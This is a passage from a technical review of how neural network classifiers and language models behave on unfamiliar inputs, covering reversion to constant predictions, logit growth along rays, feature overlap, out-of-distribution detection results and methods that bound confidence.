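The system starts to abstain before its prediction for the correct class has moved a quarter of the way to the OCS. On a familiar image, a good network predicts about 1 for the correct class and 0 for abstaining. If the prediction for the correct class moves a fraction s of the way to the OCS, it becomes 1 − 4.5s, which falls below the 0 predicted for abstaining once s exceeds 0.22.

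An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy does not default to abstaining. Abstaining is never the correct label, so the classifier's OCS gives it a probability of zero. On images it classifies no better than chance, the classifier still picks a class, and its average reward is −3.5.

Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with an ordinary classifier, which never abstained, on CIFAR-10, the furniture images and the sets of living and non-living things. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the data shifted further from the training distribution, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned more than the classifier by a growing margin.

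The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because it had no confidence threshold. If the chosen class is correct with probability p, answering earns 5p − 4 on average, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 0.8, and an ordinary classifier could abstain when its confidence was lower. The third system used such a threshold, but the researchers had first calibrated its confidence on the shifted data and treated it as an upper limit on performance. The experiment shows that the choice of loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but not that predicting rewards works better than a simple threshold.

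Unbalanced training data can also stop the network from abstaining by default. If one class made up 90% of the examples, choosing it would earn an average reward of 0.5, so a fully reverted network would choose that class instead of abstaining.

On unfamiliar inputs, a pretrained language model's predictions can revert to the average of only part of its finetuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for questions the model already knew something about, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar questions. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached half B and half C rather than the average of the whole finetuning set.

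They also taught the model to answer "I don't know" to open questions. When they gave this label to the unfamiliar training questions, the model answered "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave that answer did not vary with familiarity.

The model responded to rewards as the earlier calculation suggests. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, guessing among four options earns −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3 and abstained when that reward was 0.

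### Why this is compatible with linear growth

Because a ReLU network without biases is 1-homogeneous,

f(x) = |x| · f(x/|x|)

where |x| is the length of the input. The output is the length multiplied by a value that depends only on direction. Scaling an image changes the first factor. Rotating or redrawing it mainly changes the second, and the limits on pixel values keep the first within a fixed range.

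Kang and colleagues' theorem applies to networks whose outputs grow in proportion to the length of the input, but it covers only inputs of length 1, so this growth cannot occur. If such a network outputs 0.01 for an unfamiliar input of length 1, it outputs 10 for the same input made a thousand times longer.

The last row of the table above shows the same thing for a layer with a bias. The unfamiliar features (0.1, 0.995) gave class A a probability of 0.80, and multiplying them by ten raised it to 0.99997. The probability rose because the input's small component along the amplified direction grew far larger than the bias, even though the input was no more familiar.

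In the noise experiment of Hein and colleagues, normally trained image classifiers were less confident on unscaled, smoothed noise than on test images. But they became almost certain once the noise was scaled up far enough, as the high-confidence theorem predicts.

*Exactness at Inference* explains the difference by the type of network. It claims unlimited divergence only for regression networks without normalisation, and gives three reasons why other networks behave differently: softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits the values inside the network, and the output for distant high-dimensional inputs depends on little more than the biases. None of these explains the reversion completely. Softmax probabilities can still approach 1, Kang and colleagues found the same trends without normalisation, and the outputs of high-dimensional ReLU networks still grow along rays. The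 kind of change made to the input separates divergence from reversion better than the type of network does.

According to the same paper, reversion can be more dangerous than divergence in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurdly large number.

### Similarities in high dimensions

Ziomek and colleagues relate the findings to the neural tangent kernel. They suggest that with very many input dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is almost constant unless the inputs are large. Much of the region where the kernel is almost constant may count as OOD, so a network could give nearly constant outputs there. As noted earlier, they also remark that their condition for unbounded outputs rarely holds in high dimensions.

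In their version of the kernel, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ with n values each depends on their lengths and on

(x·x′/n + σ²) / √((|x|²/n + σ²)(|x′|²/n + σ²))

where σ² is the strength of the biases. Take n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR image, and σ² = 1. For two inputs of length 10, this expression is 0.97 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical, so the kernel hardly distinguishes between them. For two inputs of length 55, the values are 0.50 and 1. Software often rescales images so that their pixel values have a variance of about 1, which gives them a length of about 55. The explanation therefore fits faint images better than ordinary ones.

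The kernel formula can produce the OCS without this assumption. Suppose that every pair of different training points has similarity c, that each point has similarity d to itself, and that an unfamiliar input has similarity c to all N of them. The formula then simplifies to

f(x) = ȳ · Nc / (d + (N − 1)c)

where ȳ is the average training label. With c = 1, d = 2 and N = 1,000, the output is 99.9% of the average label, which is the OCS for squared error. An input that resembles no training point more than any other receives almost exactly the average.

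If an input equally similar to every training point is scaled up until those similarities double, the output also doubles and moves away from the OCS, unless the average label is zero. In a classifier with ten equally common classes and targets of 0 and 1, all ten logits start near 0.1 and grow together, so the gaps between them stay at zero. Real inputs are never equally similar to every training point, and these differences in similarity make the gaps grow.

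### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly examined the mechanism, especially whether unfamiliar inputs have shorter features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied OOD detection with 44 ImageNet models and concluded that this does not hold generally. They attribute earlier evidence for it mainly to simple networks and very long training. In SwinV2-B, a modern transformer, the length of the features before the last layer varied strongly between familiar classes and even within a class, so short features did not reliably indicate an unfamiliar image. Plain-coloured images often produced short features, as the mechanism predicts.

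This objection does not quite apply to Kang and colleagues' results. They measured the features after multiplication by the weights, which can give a small result even for a long feature vector if the weights map its direction to nearly zero. But the objection does count against equating short features with unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), which applies the mechanism to text, states that the representation of an input without learned information approaches zero length, a stronger claim than the decrease that Kang and colleagues showed.

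The size of the logits also separates familiar from unfamiliar images much better in some architectures than in others. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested the energy score. This score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it is high when at least one logit is large. The table gives the probability, averaged over five unfamiliar data sets, that a random ImageNet image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Random scores would give 50%.

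| | Energy score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network | 87% | 74% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 62% | 82% |

Unfamiliar images tended to have lower logits in both networks, but only slightly lower in Swin-B. For that network, confidence was better than the size of the logits at identifying unfamiliar images, which suggests that the gaps between logits shrank more consistently than the logits themselves.

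Unfamiliar text can lengthen a language model's internal vectors. In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on mathematics. They fitted a linear approximation to its third layer, once on mathematics questions and once on questions about religion. The approximation multiplied the length of the vectors by a median of 1.22 for mathematics and 8.49 for religion, where nearly all of the change was in a single direction.

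The same researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on linear functions. Distances between internal vectors were again larger when the functions had coefficients outside the training range. Removing selected layers brought the distances back towards normal and reduced the errors. These results show that unfamiliar inputs do not always shrink as they pass through a network.

These findings are weaker evidence about the logits, because Sharma and colleagues measured internal vectors, and the normalisation before a language model's output removes differences in vector length. Religion was also unfamiliar only relative to the additional training, since Llama's earlier training data presumably included a lot of text about it.

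Some unfamiliar inputs produce features similar to those of training inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes. The features of one left-out class overlapped so much with those of a training class that a detector based on feature distance was right only 53.7% of the time when comparing a familiar image with an unfamiliar one. The mechanism gives no reason to expect the network to revert to the OCS on such images, because the weights respond strongly to their features.

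Regression with a few numerical inputs still shows the contrast most clearly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested several methods on data beyond the training range. On the Energy data set, an ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, a kernel method that treats inputs as less similar the farther apart they are, turned back towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9.

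## Whether growing logits explain confident errors on real data

Classifiers often make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, and the growth of ReLU logits is an obvious possible cause. Ulmer and Cinà used this growth to argue that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, studied image classifiers and attributed the errors more to overlap than to logit growth. Overlap means that an unfamiliar image can produce nearly the same internal features as a training image, and therefore similar logits.

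### How uncertainty becomes flat far from the data

Ulmer and Cinà trained classifiers on the half-moons data set, in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. They then plotted the classifiers' uncertainty across the plane. Wide regions of constant certainty extended outwards from the data.

One of their measures was the predictive entropy,

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have the same probability. (The paper's description swaps these two cases, but the proof does not depend on it.) For two classes with a logit gap of m and a confidence of p, the entropy changes at a rate of −m·p·(1 − p) as m increases. Far along a ray, m grows linearly but 1 − p shrinks like exp(−m), so the rate tends to 0.

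| Logit gap | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.365 | 0.00050 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Change in entropy per unit of gap | −0.21 | −0.00045 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Their theorem that uncertainty settles at a fixed level as one input feature grows covers four measures: the largest class probability, the entropy, the variance of the class probabilities across several networks, and the mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies, so it is high when each network is certain but they disagree. The theorem applies to single ReLU networks, ensembles and MC dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with different random units turned off.

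In the first version of their paper (2020), Ulmer and Cinà assumed that class probabilities rise or fall steadily with the feature and that the network learns this. The 2021 version instead requires that the slope matrix V of the outermost region contain no zeros, which one can check for a given network. In one of their plots, about 6.3% of the points violated this condition, all in one region.

The new condition does not quite guarantee a flat surface. For example, the logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ have no zero slopes, but they differ by x₂ however large x₁ becomes. At x₂ = 1, the second class keeps a probability of 0.73, and the gradient of that probability with respect to x₂ stays at 0.20. The uncertainty still approaches a fixed value as x₁ grows, but a flat surface also requires the leading classes to have different slopes in the growing feature. Ulmer and Cinà add such a condition only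 for their separate result that confidence approaches 1.

A more serious problem for their conclusion is that uncertainty can level off at a high value. In the earlier example of five networks that split three to two between classes A and B, the entropy of the average prediction is 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two classes, and the mutual information is also 0.673. Near the training data, where the networks agree, the mutual information is close to 0. This ensemble would correctly flag the distant input, even though its uncertainty no longer changes with distance.

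In some of Ulmer and Cinà's own plots, mutual information was lowest around the training data, and an ensemble trained to make its members differ did not show the same uniform regions. They acknowledge that the final level of uncertainty seems to depend on how much the networks disagree. Their argument is therefore strongest for a single network, whose confidence approaches 1 under the stricter condition.

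### Why pictures in the plane can mislead

If confidence always rose away from the training data, it would be worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. Detectors are commonly scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Pearce and colleagues point out that softmax confidence achieves an AUROC between 75% and 99% on standard image tests. Methods designed specifically to measure uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

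They attribute this partly to the layout of the last layer. Ignoring biases, which tend to be small, the logit of class i is

w_i·z = |w_i| · |z| · cos θ_i

where z is the vector of features entering the last layer, w_i is the weight vector of class i, and θ_i is the angle between them. In the networks they examined, the weight vectors had similar lengths and pointed in almost evenly spread directions, which for three classes means 120 degrees apart. The features of each class clustered around its weight vector. That leaves a region of low confidence along the boundaries where two classes tie. An unfamiliar input counts as detected if it lands closer to a boundary than, say, 95% of the training data.

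To test whether it matters how the last layer's weight vectors are laid out, Pearce and colleagues fixed them in several arrangements and trained the other layers of a small network on three MNIST digit classes. Accuracy was at least 99.2% in every arrangement. The AUROC for distinguishing the digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing images was 98.9% when the vectors were evenly spread, but 69.5% to 73.6% in three uneven arrangements.

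Their other explanation is that a deep network learns to filter images for whatever distinguishes its classes. Unfamiliar images therefore tend to produce shorter feature vectors, similar to the shrinking that Kang and colleagues measured, or unusual combinations of features. In one test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white images, each 9 by 9 pixels. The images it classified most confidently as each digit contained recognisable traces of that digit.

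A network with two-dimensional inputs has little to filter out. Many inputs far from the data are also scaled-up training points, which Hein and colleagues had already shown to produce high confidence. Pearce and colleagues argue that unfamiliar photographs are not scaled-up versions of familiar ones, because pixel values have fixed limits.

They do not dispute that long feature vectors raise confidence. They summarise their account in a formula for K classes with weight vectors of length 1, where c is the largest of the cosines:

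confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−|z| · (c + 1/(K − 1))))

For a fixed direction of z, the logit gap in this formula grows linearly with |z|. The disagreement over whether this growth explains confident errors on real images is about which feature vectors those images produce.

The formula is reliable only when z points nearly along a class's weight vector. It assumes that z's cosine with every other class's weight vector stays at −1/(K − 1). When the weight vectors are evenly spread, z's cosines with all of them add up to 0, so the assumption holds only if c = 1. For three classes, a feature vector of length 10 at right angles to all three weight vectors has three logits of 0 and a confidence of 0.33, but the formula gives 0.987.

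### Extrapolation and overlap in a two-class example

A made-up last layer with two features, z₁ and z₂, shows how the two failures differ. The logit is z₁ for class A and −z₁ for class B, so the layer ignores z₂ and the gap between the logits is 2|z₁|. The training features of A cluster around (3, 0) and those of B around (−3, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction.

| Input | Features | Logit gap | Confidence | Standard deviations from nearest cluster centre |
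|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training input of class A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Far out along A's direction | (30, 0) | 60 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 54 |
| Unfamiliar, but among A's training features | (3.2, 0.1) | 6.4 | 0.998 | 0.4 |
| Little evidence for either class | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 5.6 |
| Unusual only in the ignored feature | (3, 8) | 6 | 0.998 | 16 |

About 95% of the training inputs have a softmax confidence above 0.987. Flagging inputs below that threshold catches only the one with little evidence for either class. A detector that measures distance from the training clusters also flags (30, 0) and (3, 8). Neither detector flags (3.2, 0.1), and no detector that uses only these features could flag it without also rejecting similar training inputs.

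Of the unfamiliar inputs, only (30, 0) has a logit gap far beyond the usual range. The network would make a confident error at (3.2, 0.1) even if the logits levelled off immediately outside the training clusters.

An example from Pearce and colleagues may well be a case of overlap. They trained a network on three classes of clothing, and it classified a handwritten digit with a confidence that rounds to 1. The digit's feature vector had a length of 5.8 and a largest cosine of 0.56, while a training image of clothing had a length of 5.4 and the same cosine. The network's confidence therefore did not require an unusually long vector, though these measurements do not prove that the two vectors nearly coincide.

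The input at (3, 8) produces a different kind of confident error, in which the network detects something unusual but the last layer discards that information. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens in trained classifiers. Small weights help separate the known classes, but they also suppress information that could reveal an unknown one. Using the features both before and after multiplication by the weights improved detection of unknown classes.

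### Estimating the damage from each failure

Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on each of five image data sets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. To explain why entropy fell short of a perfect AUROC of 100%, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and used it as a second detector. They attributed any improvement over entropy to extrapolation and the remaining shortfall to overlap.

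| Training data | AUROC using entropy | Loss from extrapolation (points) | Loss from overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap did more harm than extrapolation on average and on the three data sets of colour photographs, but less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. (The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its other figures imply 10.7.) Rounding the confidence to exactly 1, a third possible cause, made no difference in these networks.

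The 4.2 points probably overstate the role of growing logits. The method would count the input at (3, 8) as extrapolation, although its logits are the same as those of a typical training input. It also counts losses from ambiguous training images as extrapolation. The model's low confidence on these images is justified, but it lowers the detection threshold, so more unfamiliar images pass.

The figure for overlap is probably too high as well, because it includes every error of the second detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that some errors of this kind have another cause. It tested four networks trained on ImageNet, using a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the training features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space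 raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so the errors this removed came from irrelevant directions rather than overlap. But choosing the directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and directions that helped with one unfamiliar data set made detection worse on others.

### What pre-training changed

A network can avoid overlap by learning features that its own task does not require. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNetB1 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on each of five data sets (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans), again using the other four as unfamiliar data. The average AUROC was 99.5% with entropy and 100.0% with the Gaussian mixture. They estimated that extrapolation lowered AUROC by 0.2 points and overlap by 0.0.

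The comparison with the ResNet18 does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the architecture and the data sets also changed. Telling pets from satellite images may be easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

On harder tests, the features of images from inside and outside the training classes overlap more. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports results for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large image model pre-trained on internet data. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's features to separate ImageNet images from images of classes outside ImageNet. Although the classifier had seen examples of both, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images, so the researchers' description of the shortfall as irreducible is slightly too strong. Larger models reduced the overlap,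 but very slowly.

### Extreme features and absent features

In a forum comment, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, Maxime Riché proposes distinguishing inputs with extreme feature values from inputs from which the model can extract no relevant information. In the two-class example, the input at (30, 0) is the first kind and the input at (0.2, 0.3) is the second. Riché speculates that a model without usable information falls back on its baseline behaviour, citing Kang and colleagues, and that a model given extreme features may continue to behave as it does at the edge of its training data.

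The suggestion about extreme features is only partly right for a ReLU classifier, because the predicted class may stay the same beyond the edge of the data but the confidence keeps rising. It fits networks with layer normalisation better. Riché's list of regimes also includes unfamiliar mixtures of familiar features, but it omits overlap, where the features look entirely ordinary.

Measurements on real images mostly find weaker evidence for the known classes, not extreme values. *Hiding in a Plain Sight*, a workshop paper from 2024, reports that the logits of unfamiliar data tend to lie near the centre of logit space, with those of familiar data further out. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give averages for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10:

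| | CIFAR-10 (familiar) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Textures | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 9.02 | 7.69 | 7.19 | 5.54 | 5.51 |
| Average of the other logits | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Difference | 9.14 | 7.29 | 6.62 | 4.69 | 4.67 |

The difference was smallest for textures and house numbers, which resemble CIFAR-10 least. If growing logits were the main effect, it should have been largest there. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, where the difference fell from 13.5 on ImageNet to between 8.6 and 9.8 on three unfamiliar data sets. CLIP is a weaker test, however, because its logits are scaled cosines, which have a fixed upper limit.

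A smaller gap can still produce a confident error. With ten classes, an average gap of 4.67 allows a confidence of up to 0.92. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined confidence and other logit-based scores in 14 ImageNet models. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. The scores barely distinguished images of striped textures from familiar images.

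A minority of images could still have extreme logits that the averages don't show. A more direct test would select only the confident errors and check whether their logit gaps exceed those of correctly classified training images. Logit growth could explain only the errors whose gaps exceed the range seen on those training images.

Findings on the length of the feature vector are less consistent than those on the logit gap. Hassan and colleagues found that most features had a lower mean, standard deviation and maximum on unfamiliar images. But Müller and Hein found that natural images from outside ImageNet's classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, in models with and without pre-training, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. Longer vectors don't necessarily produce larger logit gaps, because the extra length may lie in directions that don't affect the logits.

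In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the lengths of the logit vectors for familiar bird images and unfamiliar images largely overlapped before special training. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its detector worked best on CIFAR-10 when it removed nearly all information about feature length, but on ImageNet when it removed only a little. Length alone is therefore a poor way to tell whether an input's features are extreme or absent.

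The distinction matters for choosing a detector. Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B features of unfamiliar images by different factors and tried to detect the images by their Mahalanobis distance. The detector flagged every unfamiliar image when they doubled the features, and none when they halved them or set them to zero. Softmax confidence tends to do the reverse, detecting images with absent features and missing those with extreme ones.

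## Methods that stop confidence from growing with distance

Temperature scaling and ACET only postpone the rise in a ReLU classifier's confidence along a ray, while layer normalisation and radial basis functions keep the logits bounded. Another option is to let the logits grow linearly and add a term that grows at least as fast, either the logit of an extra class or the uncertainty about the network's weights.

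### An extra class with a faster-growing logit

Some detectors add a class for "none of the above" and train it on unfamiliar images. An ordinary extra class gives no guarantee far from the data, because its logit is also linear along a ray and wins only if its slope happens to be the steepest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by squaring the features. If G(x) is the vector of features entering the last layer, their logits are

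known class c: w_c·G(x) + b_c

extra class: w_e·G(x)² + b_e

The square applies to each feature separately. Every weight in w_e stays positive during training because the software computes it as the exponential of an unrestricted number.

The proof shows that no known class can approach a confidence of 1, whatever the architecture. For that to happen, either the class's logit would have to grow without limit, or it would have to stay below some limit while all the others fell indefinitely. In the first case, the features must grow too, and the extra logit grows faster because it depends on their squares. The second case cannot occur because the extra logit never falls below b_e.

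A short calculation shows how much this guarantees. Let r be the length of G(x) and w_min the smallest weight in w_e. The lead of class c over the extra class is at most

|w_c|·r − w_min·r² + b_c − b_e

This is largest at r = |w_c|/(2w_min), where it equals |w_c|²/(4w_min) + b_c − b_e. The lead therefore has an upper limit, but the limit can be high. With |w_c| = 3, w_min = 0.1 and b_c − b_e = 5, the limit is 27.5, enough for a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻¹².

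For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved the stronger result that the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every ray. Far enough out, each feature is linear in t, so the known logits grow at most like t, while the extra logit grows like t². This quadratic growth requires at least one feature to keep changing. The paper's stated condition, that no two features have the same slope, is stricter than necessary and fails whenever two features stay at zero, which is common after a ReLU layer. If every feature levels off, as with layer normalisation, the extra logit also levels off and need not be the largest.

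In a made-up example, a single feature r is about 2 for familiar inputs. The logits are 3r for class A, 0 for class B and 0.1r² − 5 for the extra class.

| Feature r | 2 | 15 | 30 | 32 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 6 | 45 | 90 | 96 | 105 |
| Logit of the extra class | −4.6 | 17.5 | 85 | 97.4 | 117.5 |
| Probability of A | 0.998 | 1 − 10⁻¹² | 0.993 | 0.20 | 0.000004 |

With a weight of 0.1, the extra class falls further behind until r = 15 and takes over only at r = 31.6, about 16 times the usual feature size. Raising the weight to 1 would move the crossing to r = 4.2. The theorem does not determine the weight, so it has to be set by training.

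### Results on scaled noise and on real images

The training loss has two parts:

average cross-entropy on familiar images, with their correct classes

\+ λ · average cross-entropy on outlier images, with the extra class as the label

The outliers were 300,000 random images from an existing collection, and λ sets their weight. Rashid and colleagues compared the result with a standard network, a network with an ordinary "none" class, and two other methods, Outlier Exposure and DDU. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give all classes equal probability on outliers. DDU fits a mixture of Gaussians to a standard network's features and flags inputs where the density is low.

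The table shows how much unfamiliar data each detector accepted with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. The scaled noise is random images multiplied by 10,000. The results for ordinary data are averages over six test sets, two of which contain unscaled noise.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Standard | DDU | Outlier Exposure | "None" class | Squared extra class |
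|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary | 10.9% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| SVHN | Scaled noise | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary | 23.7% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ordinary | 51.1% | 38.0% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
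| | Ordinary | 77.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

The squared extra class also accepted none of the noise images that the researchers moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The "none" class was unreliable. Its averages of 20% and 80% over five runs, with error bars of 20 points, are consistent with each run either succeeding or failing completely. This would be expected if the extra class works only when it has the steepest slope, which happens in only some runs.

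On ordinary unfamiliar data, the "none" class did about as well as the squared version, so the improvement over the standard network there must come mostly from training on outliers, not from the faster growth. The improvement also depends on which unfamiliar images are tested. The CIFAR-100 network with the squared class accepted 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the standard network's 79.2%.

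Training from scratch with the squared class reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100. Adding the class to a trained CIFAR-100 network and fine-tuning it kept accuracy at 76.8%, but the network accepted 39.5% of the ordinary unfamiliar data instead of 25.9%. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a similar trade-off, in which a loss term that pushes the logits of outliers towards zero improved detection but lowered classification accuracy.

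An extra class can also help without a guarantee that confidence stops growing with distance. *FodFoM* (2024) trained one on synthetic outliers. Dividing the largest known-class probability by the extra class's probability separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than using the largest known-class probability alone.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it. For a two-class network, suppose the features φ are fixed and the last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit is then Gaussian, with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ.

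The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, so Kristiadi and colleagues used a standard approximation that replaces the sigmoid s(a) with Φ(a·√(π/8)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The factor √(π/8) makes the slope of Φ(a·√(π/8)) at zero equal to the sigmoid's, which is 1/4.

Averaging Φ is easy. It amounts to asking how often a standard Gaussian number falls below a·√(π/8) when a is itself random. The difference between the two is Gaussian with variance 1 + πv/8, so the answer is Φ(m·√(π/8) / √(1 + πv/8)). Turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives

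confidence = s( |m| / √(1 + πv/8) )

The formula never changes the predicted class, because the fraction is zero exactly when m is.

Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow linearly with the distance t. The mean m is proportional to the features and grows like t, while the variance v is quadratic in them and grows like t². The numerator and denominator of m/√(1 + πv/8) therefore both grow like t, and the fraction approaches a constant. If m = 2t and v = 5t², the constant is 2/√(5π/8), or about 1.43, which gives a confidence of 0.81. With fixed weights, v would be 0 and the confidence would approach 1.

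Kristiadi and colleagues proved a general upper limit for two classes. Since |m| is at most |μ||φ| and v is at least λ|φ|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the fraction is always below

|μ| / √(πλ/8)

This limit holds at every distance, but it may be high enough to allow almost any confidence. For example, with |μ| = 10 and λ = 0.01, the limit on the fraction is about 160. A second proof covers the case where all the network's weights are uncertain, using a linear approximation of how the output depends on the weights.

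They obtained the Gaussian with the Laplace approximation, which works on an already trained network. The mean is the trained weights, and the covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss around them, so a weight that hardly affects the loss gets a large variance. The curvature includes a prior, which expresses what was assumed before training about how large the weights could plausibly be. A wider prior lowers confidence on all inputs, including familiar ones, so they chose a width that kept confidence high on familiar validation images and low on uniform noise.

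The first tests used networks that separate two easily confused classes. On noise images multiplied by 100, mean confidence fell from 98.8–100% to 50.6–67.5%. But it also fell on images like the training data, for example from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair.

The theorems do not cover more than two classes, so the test with more classes was purely empirical. The table shows mean confidence on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000. The all-layer version simplifies the covariance to make it manageable.

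| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 100.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Uncertain last layer | 99.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% | 5.9% |
| Uncertain weights in all layers | 55.6% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method worked well on three data sets and failed on MNIST. The test favoured the method even where it succeeded, because the researchers had tuned the prior on the same kind of noise before scaling.

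### Whether the last layer is enough

Treating only the last layer as uncertain is much faster. On CIFAR-10, fitting the Gaussian took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer version in the table took 78 seconds to fit and 151 seconds to predict.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) criticizes the last-layer Laplace approximation for assuming a single Gaussian peak and ignoring uncertainty about the features. The review also describes a variational method that learns the last-layer distribution during training and needs only one pass per prediction.

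Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, found little practical benefit from including layers other than the last when estimating uncertainty. They compared last-layer and all-layer estimates on regression, image and text tasks, using linear approximations of trained networks. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and used the spread of its sampled predictions to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

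| | AUROC | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 84.2% | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer only | 82.3% | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The difference in AUROC was within the variation between five runs. Ensembles did best on the image tasks, but the researchers left them out of the ImageNet comparison because of the compute they require.

These results do not explain the MNIST failure. In their large image tests, Wilson and colleagues used other photographs and drawings as unfamiliar data, not noise scaled by thousands, and their theory concerns networks with random initial weights. The last layer may be enough for ordinary unfamiliar images but still give too little variance far along some rays.

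In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) argues that Bayesian methods still require too much computation for widespread use. He proposes varying all the weights, but only in combinations that leave predictions on the training data unchanged, at least when the changes are small. These variations can still change predictions on other inputs. He describes two algorithms that make this practical for large networks and reports state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs.

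### Variance that grows cubically

When the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow linearly with distance t, confidence levels off above one half unless the mean's slope is zero. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the standard deviation grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLU units with random weights.

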